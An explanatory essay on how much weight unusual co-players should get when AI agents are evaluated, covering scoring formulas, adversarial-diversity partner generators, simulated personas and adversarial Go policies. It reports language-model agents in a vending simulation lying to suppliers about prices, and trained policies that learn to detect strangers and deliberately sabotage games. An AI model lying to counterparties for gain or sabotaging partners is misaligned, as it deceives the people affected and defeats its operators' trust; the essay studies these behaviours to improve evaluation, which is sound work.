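# Diversity versus plausibility: how much unusual co-players should count when AI agents are evaluated

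## What is an exotic co-player, and what does its weight change?

Multi-agent evaluation means testing an AI agent by having it interact with other agents or with people. The agent being tested is the focal agent, and anyone it interacts with during the test is a co-player, or partner. Researchers use "partner" even when the two sides want opposite things. The pool is the set of co-players an evaluator assembles, and an episode is one complete interaction, such as a negotiation from first message to deal or breakdown.

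A co-player in an evaluation pool is exotic if it behaves like very few, or none, of the partners the agent will meet in use. An example is a supplier bot that turns down every offer, even profitable ones. Evaluators have good reason to include such partners, since strange behaviour brings out failures that ordinary behaviour does not. But when they combine the results, the final score can depend more on the weight given to exotic episodes than on anything the focal agent did.

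### How an agent gets a score

Much of the vocabulary comes from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) defined a background population as a distribution from which evaluators draw co-players. It scored the focal players by their average return (the reward a player collects over an episode), excluding the background players' returns. The focal players are the majority in some scenarios, while others place them among unfamiliar players to test whether they can pick up the local conventions.

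Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied this set-up to language-model agents in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams entered a contest with agents that all ran on the same small model. The organisers placed the agents in five text-based situations, including a fruit market where merchants haggle over prices. They modelled the background co-players on common human patterns of naive altruism, stubbornness, and cooperating only when the other side does. They kept the final scenarios and co-players hidden so that no team could tune an agent to them.

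Whatever the pool, the evaluator ends up with one result per co-player and has to turn these into a single number. Write U(i) for the focal agent's average result over its episodes with co-player i, and w(i) for the weight, the share of the final score that goes to that result. The weights add up to 1, and the score is

S = Σ w(i) × U(i)

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, use the same sum for agents that must cooperate with teammates they have never met. Their weights form a prior, the probability of each line-up of partners, which they say researchers often neglect. The usual choice is a plain average, with w(i) = 1/n for a pool of n co-players.

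### Low scores and bad acts

U(i) can record how well the agent did or how it behaved. A payoff failure is a low score, for example from a bad price or a missed deal. A conduct failure is an act the agent should not commit with any partner, such as lying.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated year of running a vending machine, is a pure payoff test. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers by email and is scored by its final bank balance. Some suppliers are honest but bargain hard, while others quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics. The company also read what the models wrote and found that the scores did not reflect how they behaved. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned the most, $15,515 on average, and never lied. GPT-6 Sol earned 7% less and lied to suppliers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which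 earned $9,235, had paid one supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competitor that its current price was $1.00. The competitor matched the invented price, so the lie succeeded in payoff terms.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

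*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) had already partly separated the two. Its main score is still what the focal players earn, but it also suggests measuring whether the background players earn less once the focal players arrive. That would detect harm to others, but not a lie that harmed no one.

### A purchasing agent and five kinds of supplier

Suppose a company wants an AI purchasing agent to negotiate deliveries, and its evaluator counts an episode as a failure only if the agent lies about a rival offer. The evaluator builds five types of co-player and runs 200 episodes with each. The types are a friendly haggler, a hard bargainer, a promise-breaker that agrees to terms and then goes back on them, a threatener that tries to get its way by intimidation, and a self-saboteur that refuses every deal, which hurts its own interests. Some training methods produce this last habit by accident. The company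 also estimates how often the agent will meet each type, and those estimated shares are the deployment distribution. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the estimates.

| Co-player | Episodes with a lie, out of 200 | Failure rate | Share of real negotiations | Expected lies per 100,000 real negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly haggler | 1 | 0.5% | 80% | 400 |
| Hard bargainer | 4 | 2% | 17% | 340 |
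| Promise-breaker | 20 | 10% | 2.5% | 250 |
| Threatener | 60 | 30% | 0.49% | 147 |
| Self-saboteur | 160 | 80% | 0.01% | 8 |

With equal weights, the agent lies in 24.5% of episodes, or 245 out of 1,000. With the deployment shares as weights, the rate is about 1.1%, or 1,145 lies in 100,000 negotiations. In the worst case, which amounts to putting all the weight on the self-saboteur, it is 80%. All three rates are calculated correctly from the same 1,000 episodes. They differ mostly because of the self-saboteur, which accounts for 65% of the lies under equal weights and less than 1% under deployment weights.

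Weights can also change which of two agents looks better. Suppose a second purchasing agent lies in 3% of episodes whoever the supplier is, so all three readings give it 3%. It does much better than the first agent on the equal-weight and worst-case readings, but worse on the deployment reading. A company has to choose its weights before it compares the two agents, or it will adopt some without noticing.

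Scoring the same test by payoff would give a different result again. Villin and colleagues measure both worst-case score and worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the best score anyone could achieve with a given partner and the score the focal agent got. They recommend the worst-case score where falling below some threshold is intolerable, as in surgery. No negotiator can close a deal with the self-saboteur, so an agent that fails to close one has zero regret over the missed deal. An evaluator who looked only at regret would therefore miss that the agent lies to this supplier four times out of five.

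### Equal weights are also a choice

With a plain average, whoever fills the pool decides which partners matter. If we add four near-copies of the self-saboteur that differ only in how politely they refuse, and the agent treats them all alike, the same agent's equal-weight failure rate rises from 24.5% to about 49%. If we add four more friendly hagglers instead, it falls to about 14%.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, describe this problem in tests of AI systems generally. Two hundred tasks that look different may test the same skill, yet each counts separately in the average. Elo ratings, the chess system that rates players by wins and losses, have the same weakness, because an agent's rating rises if someone adds many copies of an opponent it beats. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, define clone invariance as the property that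 copying an entry changes no rating, and note that the uniform average lacks it. They also point out that anyone can submit any prompt any number of times to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, so many similar prompts that suit one model could raise its score.

This can happen without anyone cheating, because programs that generate co-players tend to produce some kinds of behaviour far more often than others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this in *ZSC-Eval* when building test partners for cooperative games. An agent that happens to do well with the common kinds then looks better than it is. To correct for this, they compare candidate co-players by best response, the policy that earns the most with each one, and pick a subset whose best responses differ widely. A second supplier who looks different from the first but is best handled the same way would add little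 to such a subset.

An older case is the series of computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. Programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In the second tournament, each of the 63 entries played every other entry, itself and a random player, and was ranked by its average payoff. The weights therefore depended on who happened to submit a program. Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move, won. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs. When they added strategies from outside the original field, they found that the field had especially favoured Tit for Tat, which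 was hard to move from first place as long as the original entries were in the majority. Several obscure entries did well against a more varied set of opponents.

Rankings don't always change this much. Smith and colleagues combined their contest results by Elo and by three other methods, and the same three agents ranked highest every time. That is reassuring for a contest but less helpful to the purchasing company, which needs to know how often its agent will lie. A rate can change twentyfold while the ranking stays the same.

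Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which takes its weights from the equilibrium of a game played over the evaluation results, so that extra copies have no effect. The method covers strictly competitive two-player games, and Marris and colleagues extended clone invariance to games with any number of players and mixed interests. Both guarantees apply to exact copies, but real pools contain near-copies, so *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tests ranking methods by adding eight clones with slightly different average scores to a set of eight agents.

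*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects to all such methods on the grounds that if copies of a task make no difference, evaluators cannot mark a task as important. This is a serious problem for the purchasing company. If eighty of its hundred actual suppliers are friendly hagglers, a clone-invariant score ignores that fact, just as it ignores sixty friendly hagglers in a generated pool, who may be there only by an accident of the generator. Removing duplicates solves the problem of an arbitrary pool, but it does not show how common each kind of co-player is in deployment.

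### Rare, irrational, harmful

A co-player is exotic if the agent will rarely meet it. Rarity alone doesn't make the co-player irrational or failures against it unimportant, though people easily assume both.

The self-saboteur is both rare and irrational, which may be why the two properties seem to go together. The threatener is rare too, but it isn't irrational if threats get it better terms. Irrational partners can be common. Most buyers have probably met a supplier who acted against his own interest by walking away from a profitable contract because an email annoyed him. Rarity also depends on the agent's job. A threatener is exotic for an agent that orders office supplies but routine for one that collects debts.

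Harm is separate from both. Suppose a lie costs the company $100 to fix with most suppliers, but $10,000 with a threatener, who will use it to sue. Threateners then make up 0.49% of negotiations, about 13% of the lies and about 94% of the money lost. A deployment weight doesn't account for this harm because it reflects only how often each co-player appears. An evaluator who cares about harm has to include it in U(i), by adding up costs instead of counting lies.

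### Two opposite errors

One error is to be alarmed by failures with partners the agent rarely meets. A company that reads 24.5% as a forecast might shelve an agent that would lie in about one real negotiation in 87. That may still be too often, but the repair would start in a different place. Most of the test failures come from self-saboteurs, while most of the lies in real use would be told to friendly hagglers and hard bargainers, because they are so much more common.

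The other error is to be reassured by results from a pool that lacks the dangerous partners. If the evaluator had tested only friendly hagglers and hard bargainers, who make up 97% of the business, the agent would have lied in 5 of 400 episodes, or about 0.8% after weighting the two types by how common they are. The company would not have learned about the partners who account for 35% of the lies and, at the costs above, 95% of the losses.

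Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) make this case about simulated users in *Persona Generators*. Developers usually try to match the statistics of a real population, but extreme users make up such a small share that a pool can match very well without them. They warn that this can create a "false sense of robustness". They prefer to aim for coverage, meaning that the pool spans the whole range of possible behaviour, however rare. Evaluators can later re-sample a pool with full coverage to fit a particular population. The purchasing company could do that with its five types if it had an estimate of their shares. It could not do so with only two types, because reweighting cannot produce results for suppliers the agent never faced.

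## Why do methods that seek diversity produce partners nobody would meet?

A pool with good coverage is hard to build by hand, because someone has to think of each strange co-player and program it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train varied co-players automatically, mostly in small cooperative games where both players share one score. In adversarial diversity, a well-known family of methods, the same formula that finds styles of play other methods miss also produces partners that wreck the game on purpose.

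### Rewarding incompatibility

The obvious approach is to train policies, the rules by which agents pick their actions, to behave differently from one another. However, trivial differences are enough to meet this goal. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a humanoid robot that wiggles a finger at some point instead of learning a new way to walk. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes pairs of cooks who divide the work identically but take different routes around the kitchen.

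Adversarial diversity looks at the score instead. Train two pairs of players separately, then swap partners. If the score holds up, the differences between the pairs didn't matter. If it collapses, the pairs were presumably relying on different conventions, as drivers do who keep to different sides of the road. An agent paired with a copy of itself is in self-play, and an agent paired with a different one is in cross-play. The method trains each new policy π to do well in self-play and badly in cross-play, by maximising

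D(π) = U(π, π) − λ × max U(π, π′)

Here U(π, π′) is the average score when π plays with π′, the maximum runs over the policies already in the pool, and λ is a positive number that sets how much incompatibility counts.

Minimising cross-play can work well. Sarkar and colleagues tested it in a game with two incompatible ways to score, one much harder to find by chance. It reliably found both, whereas a method that rewarded different-looking actions almost always found the easy one twice. But in that game neither player could see the other's moves, so neither could tell who its partner was.

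### Two conventions and a saboteur

Now suppose two robots that can see each other have to carry a crate out of a warehouse (the game and its numbers are invented). They score 10 if both head for the same door, and 4 if they choose different doors and lose time settling on one. Either robot can also drop the crate, in which case they score 0.

| | Left | Right | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 10 | 4 | 0 |
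| **Right** | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| **Drop** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before choosing, each robot may flash a light that the other sees but that doesn't affect the score. The pool so far holds one policy, which always goes left and never flashes. There are three candidates for the second slot.

| Candidate | Self-play | Cross-play | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10λ |
| Always go right | 10 | 4 | 10 − 4λ |
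| Flash, then go left if the partner flashed too, otherwise drop the crate | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Tuning λ doesn't help, because the crate-dropper wins for every positive value. It also adds no new convention, because it goes left when paired with a copy of itself, just like the policy already in the pool. The pool is now as diverse as it can be when measured by cross-play, but it still contains no policy whose convention is to use the right-hand door.

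Researchers call the flash a handshake and the crate-dropping self-sabotage. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines self-sabotage as behaviour that goes against an agent's own incentive in the underlying game and results from some other objective used in training. It can happen without a handshake. In one of the paper's matrix games, a player has an action that is worse than another whatever the partner does. A player trained with adversarial diversity picks it anyway, because it lowers the self-play score by only 0.1 points and the cross-play score by a full point.

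### The missing probability

Sarkar and colleagues derive the objective from something more sensible. Take every partner the agent might meet in deployment, find the pool member that does best with that partner, and average those scores. Adding a policy π to the pool raises this average by at least

p(π) × [U(π, π) − max U(π, π′)]

where p(π) is the probability of meeting π. The bracket is D with λ set to 1. The factor in front is a deployment share, and the training objective leaves it out.

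In the warehouse, suppose 20% of the robots go right and one in a thousand drops the crate when it meets a stranger. Weighted by probability, the right-hand convention is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 and the crate-dropper 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. Without that weighting, the values are 6 and 10, so the crate-dropper ranks higher. Exotic co-players arise largely because the search favours partners that would matter a great deal if the agent met them, and has no term for how likely that is. Sarkar and colleagues themselves remark that a saboteur's p(π) would be very low.

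### Sabotage in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They exchange a limited number of hints and try to stack the cards in order, for up to 25 points. The team loses one of its three lives whenever someone plays a card that doesn't fit, and it scores 0 if it loses all three, so a player can easily wreck the game.

Cui and colleagues trained new policies to be incompatible with each of four existing bots, one of which imitated human players. In about a quarter of the training games, the new policy played with the bot and received its reward with the sign flipped. In the rest, it played with itself. The policies met this objective very well, scoring almost 24 points in self-play and practically nothing with the bots.

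The researchers then counted sabotages, meaning cards that a player put down although the hints showed they were unplayable. The new policies averaged between 1.14 and 2.36 sabotages per game with the bots they had trained against, compared with about 0.06 for a well-behaved agent playing with its own copy. These counts understate the problem, because the policy with the lowest count often played cards it had no hints about, which is terrible play but not sabotage by the strict definition.

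The policies also averaged 1.57 sabotages per game with bots they had not trained against, so they had learned more than a style that clashed with one particular bot. They had learned to detect whether their partner was a copy of themselves and to lose deliberately if it wasn't.

Cui and colleagues call adapting to such partners "a non-goal", because these partners play badly on purpose and don't represent a different way of playing. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2024), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, argue instead that generators should not rule out self-sabotaging policies, since real teammates may use them. They barely test this, because they hid information about the teammate in their matrix game so that sabotage could not arise, and they list ways of discouraging it as future work. The disagreement is about p(π), the probability of meeting such a partner,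 which neither side estimates. Few Hanabi teammates seem likely to lose on purpose when paired with strangers, but a trader who refuses to deal with outsiders is more plausible.

### Hiding who the partner is

Both of the early repairs, from 2023, try to stop a policy from telling self-play and cross-play apart.

Cui and colleagues' version, ADVERSITY, relies on the hidden cards, which make what a player has seen so far compatible with many different hands. At each training step, the program draws one of these hands. With some probability, it treats all the earlier moves as the existing bot's, has that bot make the next one, and rewards the policy for a low score. Otherwise, it treats the partner as sharing the policy's own conventions and rewards a high score. The policy sees the same history in both cases, so nothing in the history can serve as a cue for sabotage.

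Sabotages fell to at most 0.10 per game. The new policies scored between 1.9 and 9.1 points with the bots they had trained against, so they were worse than the saboteurs by the original objective. But they were much better test partners, because their scores with other bots varied with how similar the styles were instead of dropping to nearly zero every time. The method's drawbacks are that it needs a lot of computing power and requires hidden information.

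Many games, such as Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make soup together, hide nothing from the players. Sarkar and colleagues describe a handshake in Overcooked in which one cook leaves a plate in an odd place and sabotages the game if the other doesn't pick it up. Their method, CoMeDi, adds a third kind of training game, called mixed-play. For a random number of steps, the program picks each player's moves at random from either the new policy or an existing one. Then the new policy takes over both players and earns the normal reward. A policy that sabotages the game after a failed handshake will therefore often reduce its own reward, because it now controls both players.

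In the warehouse, suppose the takeover always comes just after the lights. Both robots have flashed in only a quarter of the games, so the crate-dropper delivers a quarter of the crates and averages 2.5. The policy that always goes right ignores the lights and averages 10. If λ is 1 and the objective adds β times this mixed-play score, that policy beats this crate-dropper when β exceeds about 0.53.

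The mixed-play weight, β, also has to be chosen carefully in practice. Sarkar and colleagues built a game in which two players move along a short line and score by landing on the same spot, while stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off in 16% of cross-play games. At β = 0.5 no player did, and the new convention scored perfectly in self-play. At β = 1 the new policy began to copy the old convention, and 24% of cross-play games had perfect scores.

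Twenty-five people also played Overcooked with agents trained on the different pools. In one kitchen, the agent trained on a CoMeDi pool averaged 3.68, against 2.48 for one trained on a pool from cross-play minimisation alone. In a simpler kitchen the gap was smaller, 4.72 to 4.28. So the repair seems to produce partners that teach an agent more about people. Its known weakness is that if signals carry no penalty and players can send them at every step, a policy can repeat the handshake after the takeover.

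### Conventions the measure passes over

Eliminating sabotage would not by itself give good coverage. Rahman and colleagues showed that the usual diversity measures can also miss useful conventions that work tolerably well with others.

One of their games has two agents walking to the corners of a grid. They earn 10 if they meet at corner A or B, and 8 if they meet at C or D. If one goes to A or B and the other to C or D, they earn 6. The remaining mismatches, A with B and C with D, earn nothing. There are four conventions here, and a good pool would have one partner for each. An appendix to *Minimum Coverage Sets* compares that pool with one that has two partners heading for A and two for B:

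| Pool | Total self-play | Total cross-play | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 36 | 48 | 36 − 48λ |
| A, A, B, B | 40 | 40 | 40 − 40λ |

This version of the objective subtracts the total cross-play score over all pairs, counted in both orders, instead of only the highest cross-play score. The pool with duplicates scores highest for every positive λ, although an agent trained on it never meets a partner who heads for C or D. The objective penalizes a convention for being partly compatible with others, but such compatibility may well be common among ordinary partners, who can usually work together, if imperfectly.

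Rahman and colleagues proposed a different target, the minimum coverage set, which has as few policies as possible while still including a best response to every partner who could exist. Their algorithm, L-BRDiv, only requires each generated partner to do slightly better with its intended teammate than with any other, and it adjusts the penalties for breaking this rule during training. It found all four corners, and neither of the two comparison methods did. But this target again ignores how likely each partner is, so the set must include a policy for a partner no one will ever meet if that partner needs a response of its own.

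### Choosing partners by their best responses

ZSC-Eval, the toolkit by Wang and colleagues, picks partners whose best responses differ. It trains each candidate on the game's normal reward plus bonuses or penalties for particular events, and doesn't minimise cross-play. Keeping the normal reward is meant to prevent sabotage. It then trains an approximate best response to each candidate and counts the events in that best response's play.

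These counts form a vector θ(i) for each candidate i. The similarity of two candidates is the product θ(i)·θ(j), and the diversity of a group is the determinant of its table of similarities. For two candidates, this is

|θ(1)|² × |θ(2)|² − (θ(1)·θ(2))²

Suppose the best response to either of two cooks is to fetch three onions and no plates. Both vectors are then (3, 0), and the determinant is 81 − 81 = 0, even if the two cooks look very different. If the best response to the second cook is instead to fetch three plates and no onions, the second vector is (0, 3) and the determinant is 81 − 0 = 81. The program searches for the group with the largest determinant, which keeps out redundant partners.

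The formula doesn't account for how common each partner is. If 95% of real cooks need onions and 5% need plates, the best group of two still has one of each, and each counts for half the score in a plain average. Yet Wang and colleagues take the variety of their partners as a sign that the pool can approximate the partners an agent will meet in deployment.

Wang and colleagues' comparison with human players is better evidence. They ranked five training methods by how well the resulting agents did with people, then ranked them again using generated partners. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.90 and 1.00 in two kitchens, compared with 0.70 and 0.10 when the test partners came from ordinary self-play. This is encouraging, but five methods are too few to be conclusive. They also concede that designers cannot list every event that will matter in deployment.

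### Newer generators, same weights

Most work since 2025 has tried to generate partners more efficiently and make them less destructive. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) reports that training on simulated games, including self-play games that start from positions reached in cross-play, reduces self-sabotage without separate mixed-play. Lauffer and colleagues, who found that CoMeDi still produced saboteurs in their tests, require each partner to be a best response to some possible teammate.

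*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces cross-play minimisation with a penalty on partners for entering certain states of the game, which forces them to find other ways to do the task. As training proceeds, the method less often penalises states that are essential to the task. In a game where four agents must spread out to four destinations, agents trained this way scored 957 with partners from separate training runs, while five earlier methods scored between 77 and 236. The method therefore sets how often each kind of partner appears in training by how well that partner can still do the task, not by how often anyone will meet it.

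Older generators are still used for evaluation. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for testing agents with unfamiliar teammates, includes partners made with L-BRDiv and CoMeDi, along with hand-written partners and some derived from human play. It weights all partners equally, which it describes as common practice. A low score may only reflect a weak teammate, so the library divides the focal agent's score with each partner by the best score any policy is known to reach with that partner.

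Saboteurs make that correction unreliable. If a robot always drops the crate, every policy scores 0 with it, as with the supplier that refuses every deal. With the handshake robot, a policy that flashes its light would score 10, so a focal agent that scores 0 looks like a complete failure, although an agent that has never met this robot has no reason to flash. If the evaluator's own search for a best response also misses the flash, the best known score is 0 and the focal agent no longer appears to have failed. *JaxAHT* reports that training from scratch tends to underestimate best-response scores, so the focal agent's evaluation could depend on whether a training run happened to find the flash. A low score with a saboteur is evidence against the focal agent only if some policy could have done better with no more information than the focal agent had.

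## What do realistic pools miss?

An evaluator who wants no saboteurs in the pool could draw co-players in the proportions the agent will meet in real use. The unweighted average of the results then estimates how well the agent will do. But this sample may contain too few rare partners to show how the agent does with them. Programs that imitate ordinary people also tend to produce a narrower range of behaviour than real people. And some partners deal with an agent because they have found a weakness in it, so their share of past dealings is a poor guide to how often they will turn up.

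### Rare partners in a sample

Suppose the evaluator tests the purchasing agent in 1,000 negotiations, with suppliers drawn in the same proportions as in deployment. The self-saboteur makes up 0.01% of suppliers, so the probability that it never appears is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. The evaluator would need about 30,000 negotiations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about two million to collect 200 episodes with it, as many as the equal-weight test had.

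Missing the self-saboteur does little harm, because lies to it account for only 8 of the 1,145 lies expected in 100,000 negotiations. Missing the threatener matters more, because lies to it cause 94% of the losses at the costs assumed earlier. A threatener will appear about five times in 1,000 negotiations, and the agent lies to it 30% of the time, so an evaluator who runs 1,000 negotiations has about a 23% chance of seeing no such lie. Most other evaluations of that size would contain one, two or three, which is too few to estimate a rate.

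A perfect record also proves less than it seems to. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate still allowed is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

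After 1,000 negotiations without a lie, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 lies in 100,000 negotiations. This limit is for all suppliers combined. Threateners are 0.49% of suppliers, so an agent could lie to 61% of them and stay within the limit, provided it never lied to anyone else. If it lied only to self-saboteurs, it could lie to every one of them and still be far below the limit.

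The formula also assumes that episodes are independent, and in simulated tests they often aren't. Suppose a program invents ten suppliers and the agent negotiates with each of them 100 times. If the agent treats each supplier much the same way every time, the evaluator has closer to ten independent observations than 1,000. Even if the agent never lies in the test, it might still lie to about 26% of the suppliers the program could invent.

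An evaluator can easily add partners it already knows about. A company that knows threateners exist, for example, can deliberately run 200 episodes with them and correct for their rarity afterwards, although it first needs a co-player that behaves like a threatener.

### Simulated people are too alike

Besides replaying recorded conversations, an evaluator can get realistic partners by telling a language model to act as a persona, a written description of a person. A set of personas can match the frequencies of a real population or, as Paglieri and colleagues prefer, cover the whole range of possible behaviour. One supplier in 200 is a threatener, which works out to half a supplier in a pool of 100. A pool that matches frequencies can round this down to zero, but one that covers the range has to include a threatener.

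Language models asked for diverse people tend to produce agreeable stereotypes. Paglieri and colleagues therefore searched for a better program for writing personas. The program takes a short description of a setting, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and a few axes along which people might differ. It writes a brief sketch of each persona that sets its position on each axis, then expands each sketch into a full description.

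The search started from three hand-made versions of the program. In each of 500 rounds, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the code. Its instructions ranged from asking for the extreme ends of each axis to "Make it crazy with a capital C". For each questionnaire, a smaller model then played 25 personas from the new program, answering on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The search kept the programs whose personas gave the most varied answers, by six measures. The questionnaires covered 50 settings, from Viking warriors' beliefs about Valhalla to job losses caused by AI in 2035, and the researchers held ten of them back for a final test.

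On those ten, the best program's personas covered 82% of the space of possible answers, compared with 73% for personas built from US demographic statistics and 44% for personas consisting only of a name. Coverage alone has the same weakness as adversarial diversity, because unusual answers raise it whether or not any human would give them.

Paglieri and colleagues therefore also compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 people's answers to the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire about personality traits such as agreeableness. They measured how many personas fell within the bounds of the human answers, how much of the human distribution the personas covered, and how much the two distributions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

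| Source of the 100 personas | Within human bounds | Human distribution covered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best evolved program | 98.0% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to maximise diversity | 100% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| US demographic data | 100% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Invented childhood and later memories | 100% | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| Name only | 100% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The program evolved for range also matched human frequencies best, even though it wasn't selected for that. The other pools were so bunched together that spreading them out brought them closer to real people. Two in a hundred of the program's personas fell outside the human bounds, so an evaluator who checked only whether each persona was humanly possible would have ranked it last and found nothing wrong with the pool of bare names. Even the best pool missed 37% of the human distribution.

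Three language models also judged 1,000 of the evolved program's personas, rating 93.0%, 97.7% and 99.2% of them realistic for their settings. The few they rejected were mildly odd, such as a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge-fund manager. These ratings suggest that few of the personas are nonsensical, but they don't establish that such people exist. If the models share a narrow idea of people, they may also make the same mistakes. The human comparison is stronger evidence, but it has two limitations. The 1,000 people had taken a personality test online, so they were not a random sample. The questionnaires used in the search were also modelled on four existing ones, including the Big Five Inventory.

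For the purchasing company, the larger gap is between answering a questionnaire and negotiating. A persona that agrees it is quick to anger may still never think of threatening a lawsuit to get a better price. Paglieri and colleagues tried a less restricted test, in which pairs of personas argued after a car crash. Personas from the older methods stayed polite and cooperative even after a distracted driver had badly damaged their cars. The evolved ones lost their tempers, and one promised to pursue the other driver through every legal avenue. That is closer to a negotiator who makes threats, but neither driver had anything to win or lose, so the test doesn't show whether such a persona would use threats strategically.

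### Accurate about each choice, narrow as a group

Basing personas on real people's records can make their variety more realistic. *The Persona Fidelity Gap*, a 2026 study of online shoppers, tested this with about 268,000 people who had reviewed products on Amazon. The researchers used the reviews to build a map in which shoppers with similar preferences lie close together, then placed personas on the same map. By one measure, personas based on a real shopper's history were about thirty times closer to the real population than freely invented ones.

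Yet the personas based on real histories covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real preferences. They also resembled one another far more than real shoppers do. On a similarity scale where 1 means two people's preferences point in exactly the same direction, personas in the same group scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while matched groups of real shoppers scored between 0.56 and 0.68. The results held for two language models and four sets of products. The coverage figures can't be compared directly with Paglieri and colleagues' 62.9%, which measures coverage of personality traits rather than product preferences.

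The same personas did well when the researchers checked them one product at a time, with ranking accuracy between 72% and 85%. Both results can be true if, for example, 80% of shoppers prefer a quiet kettle to a fast one. A hundred personas who all choose the quiet kettle predict the choice correctly for 80% of shoppers, but none of them wants the fast one. An evaluator who validates simulated partners by how often they predict a real person's choice can therefore approve a pool in which everyone behaves like the majority.

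The problem extends beyond stated preferences. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared real users' first clicks in usability tests with those of simulated users. When the model simulated many different personas one at a time, they picked an average of only 1.16 different options per task. Asking the model to answer for a whole population in a single prompt produced results closer to the real clicks.

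More detailed descriptions may not help either. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that richer personas made the simulated people behave less variedly. Training a model for role-play can also reduce its coverage of human behaviour. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 when developers trained a language model further to play characters. The same study found that models that follow their personas faithfully tend to exaggerate them. Simulated people described as high or low on a trait end up at opposite extremes, which looks like variety but leaves out everyone in between.

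*Diversifying Multiple Generative Agents by Aligning with Human Populations* uses recorded human responses to pick a set of simulated people, aiming to give each real person a close match. In education and crowdsourcing tasks, its sets represented real populations better than those from earlier methods. But it minimises the average distance between a real person and the nearest match. A kind of person who makes up one in 200 of the population gets only 1/200 of the weight in that average, so a small set can still leave that kind of person out.

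### Partners who come because of the weakness

Even a perfect copy of today's suppliers could mislead the purchasing company, because weighting partners by deployment share assumes that the agent's faults don't affect which partners turn up. That assumption fails when a partner can profit from a fault. Suppose suppliers learn that threats make the agent lie and that they can sue over the lies. If threateners rise from 0.49% to 5% of negotiations and the other types keep their relative shares, the lie rate rises from 1.1% to 2.5% and the losses grow almost tenfold, even though the agent hasn't changed. Self-saboteurs wouldn't become more common in this way, because they gain nothing from the agent's lies.

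The best-documented example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo.

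Each opponent practised against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones once it was winning often enough. The researchers could feed any position to KataGo's neural network and see its response, but had no access to the network's internal settings. The opponent used those responses to predict KataGo's replies when it planned its moves.

The first opponent won 99.9% of its games by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo played with little or no search, so it hardly looked ahead. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the opponent lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

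Repeating the training against the patched version, however, produced an opponent with a different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then encloses the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The new opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one step of looking ahead), a search setting at which KataGo is well above human level. With KataGo at ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games.

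By normal standards, this opponent is a bad Go player. A novice on the team beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, the project's page of game records. A pool of realistic Go players, from beginners to professionals, would have contained nothing like it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. With so many games and no known exploits, the 3/n formula would give a very low estimated failure rate. That estimate might have been correct for people playing Go in the usual way.

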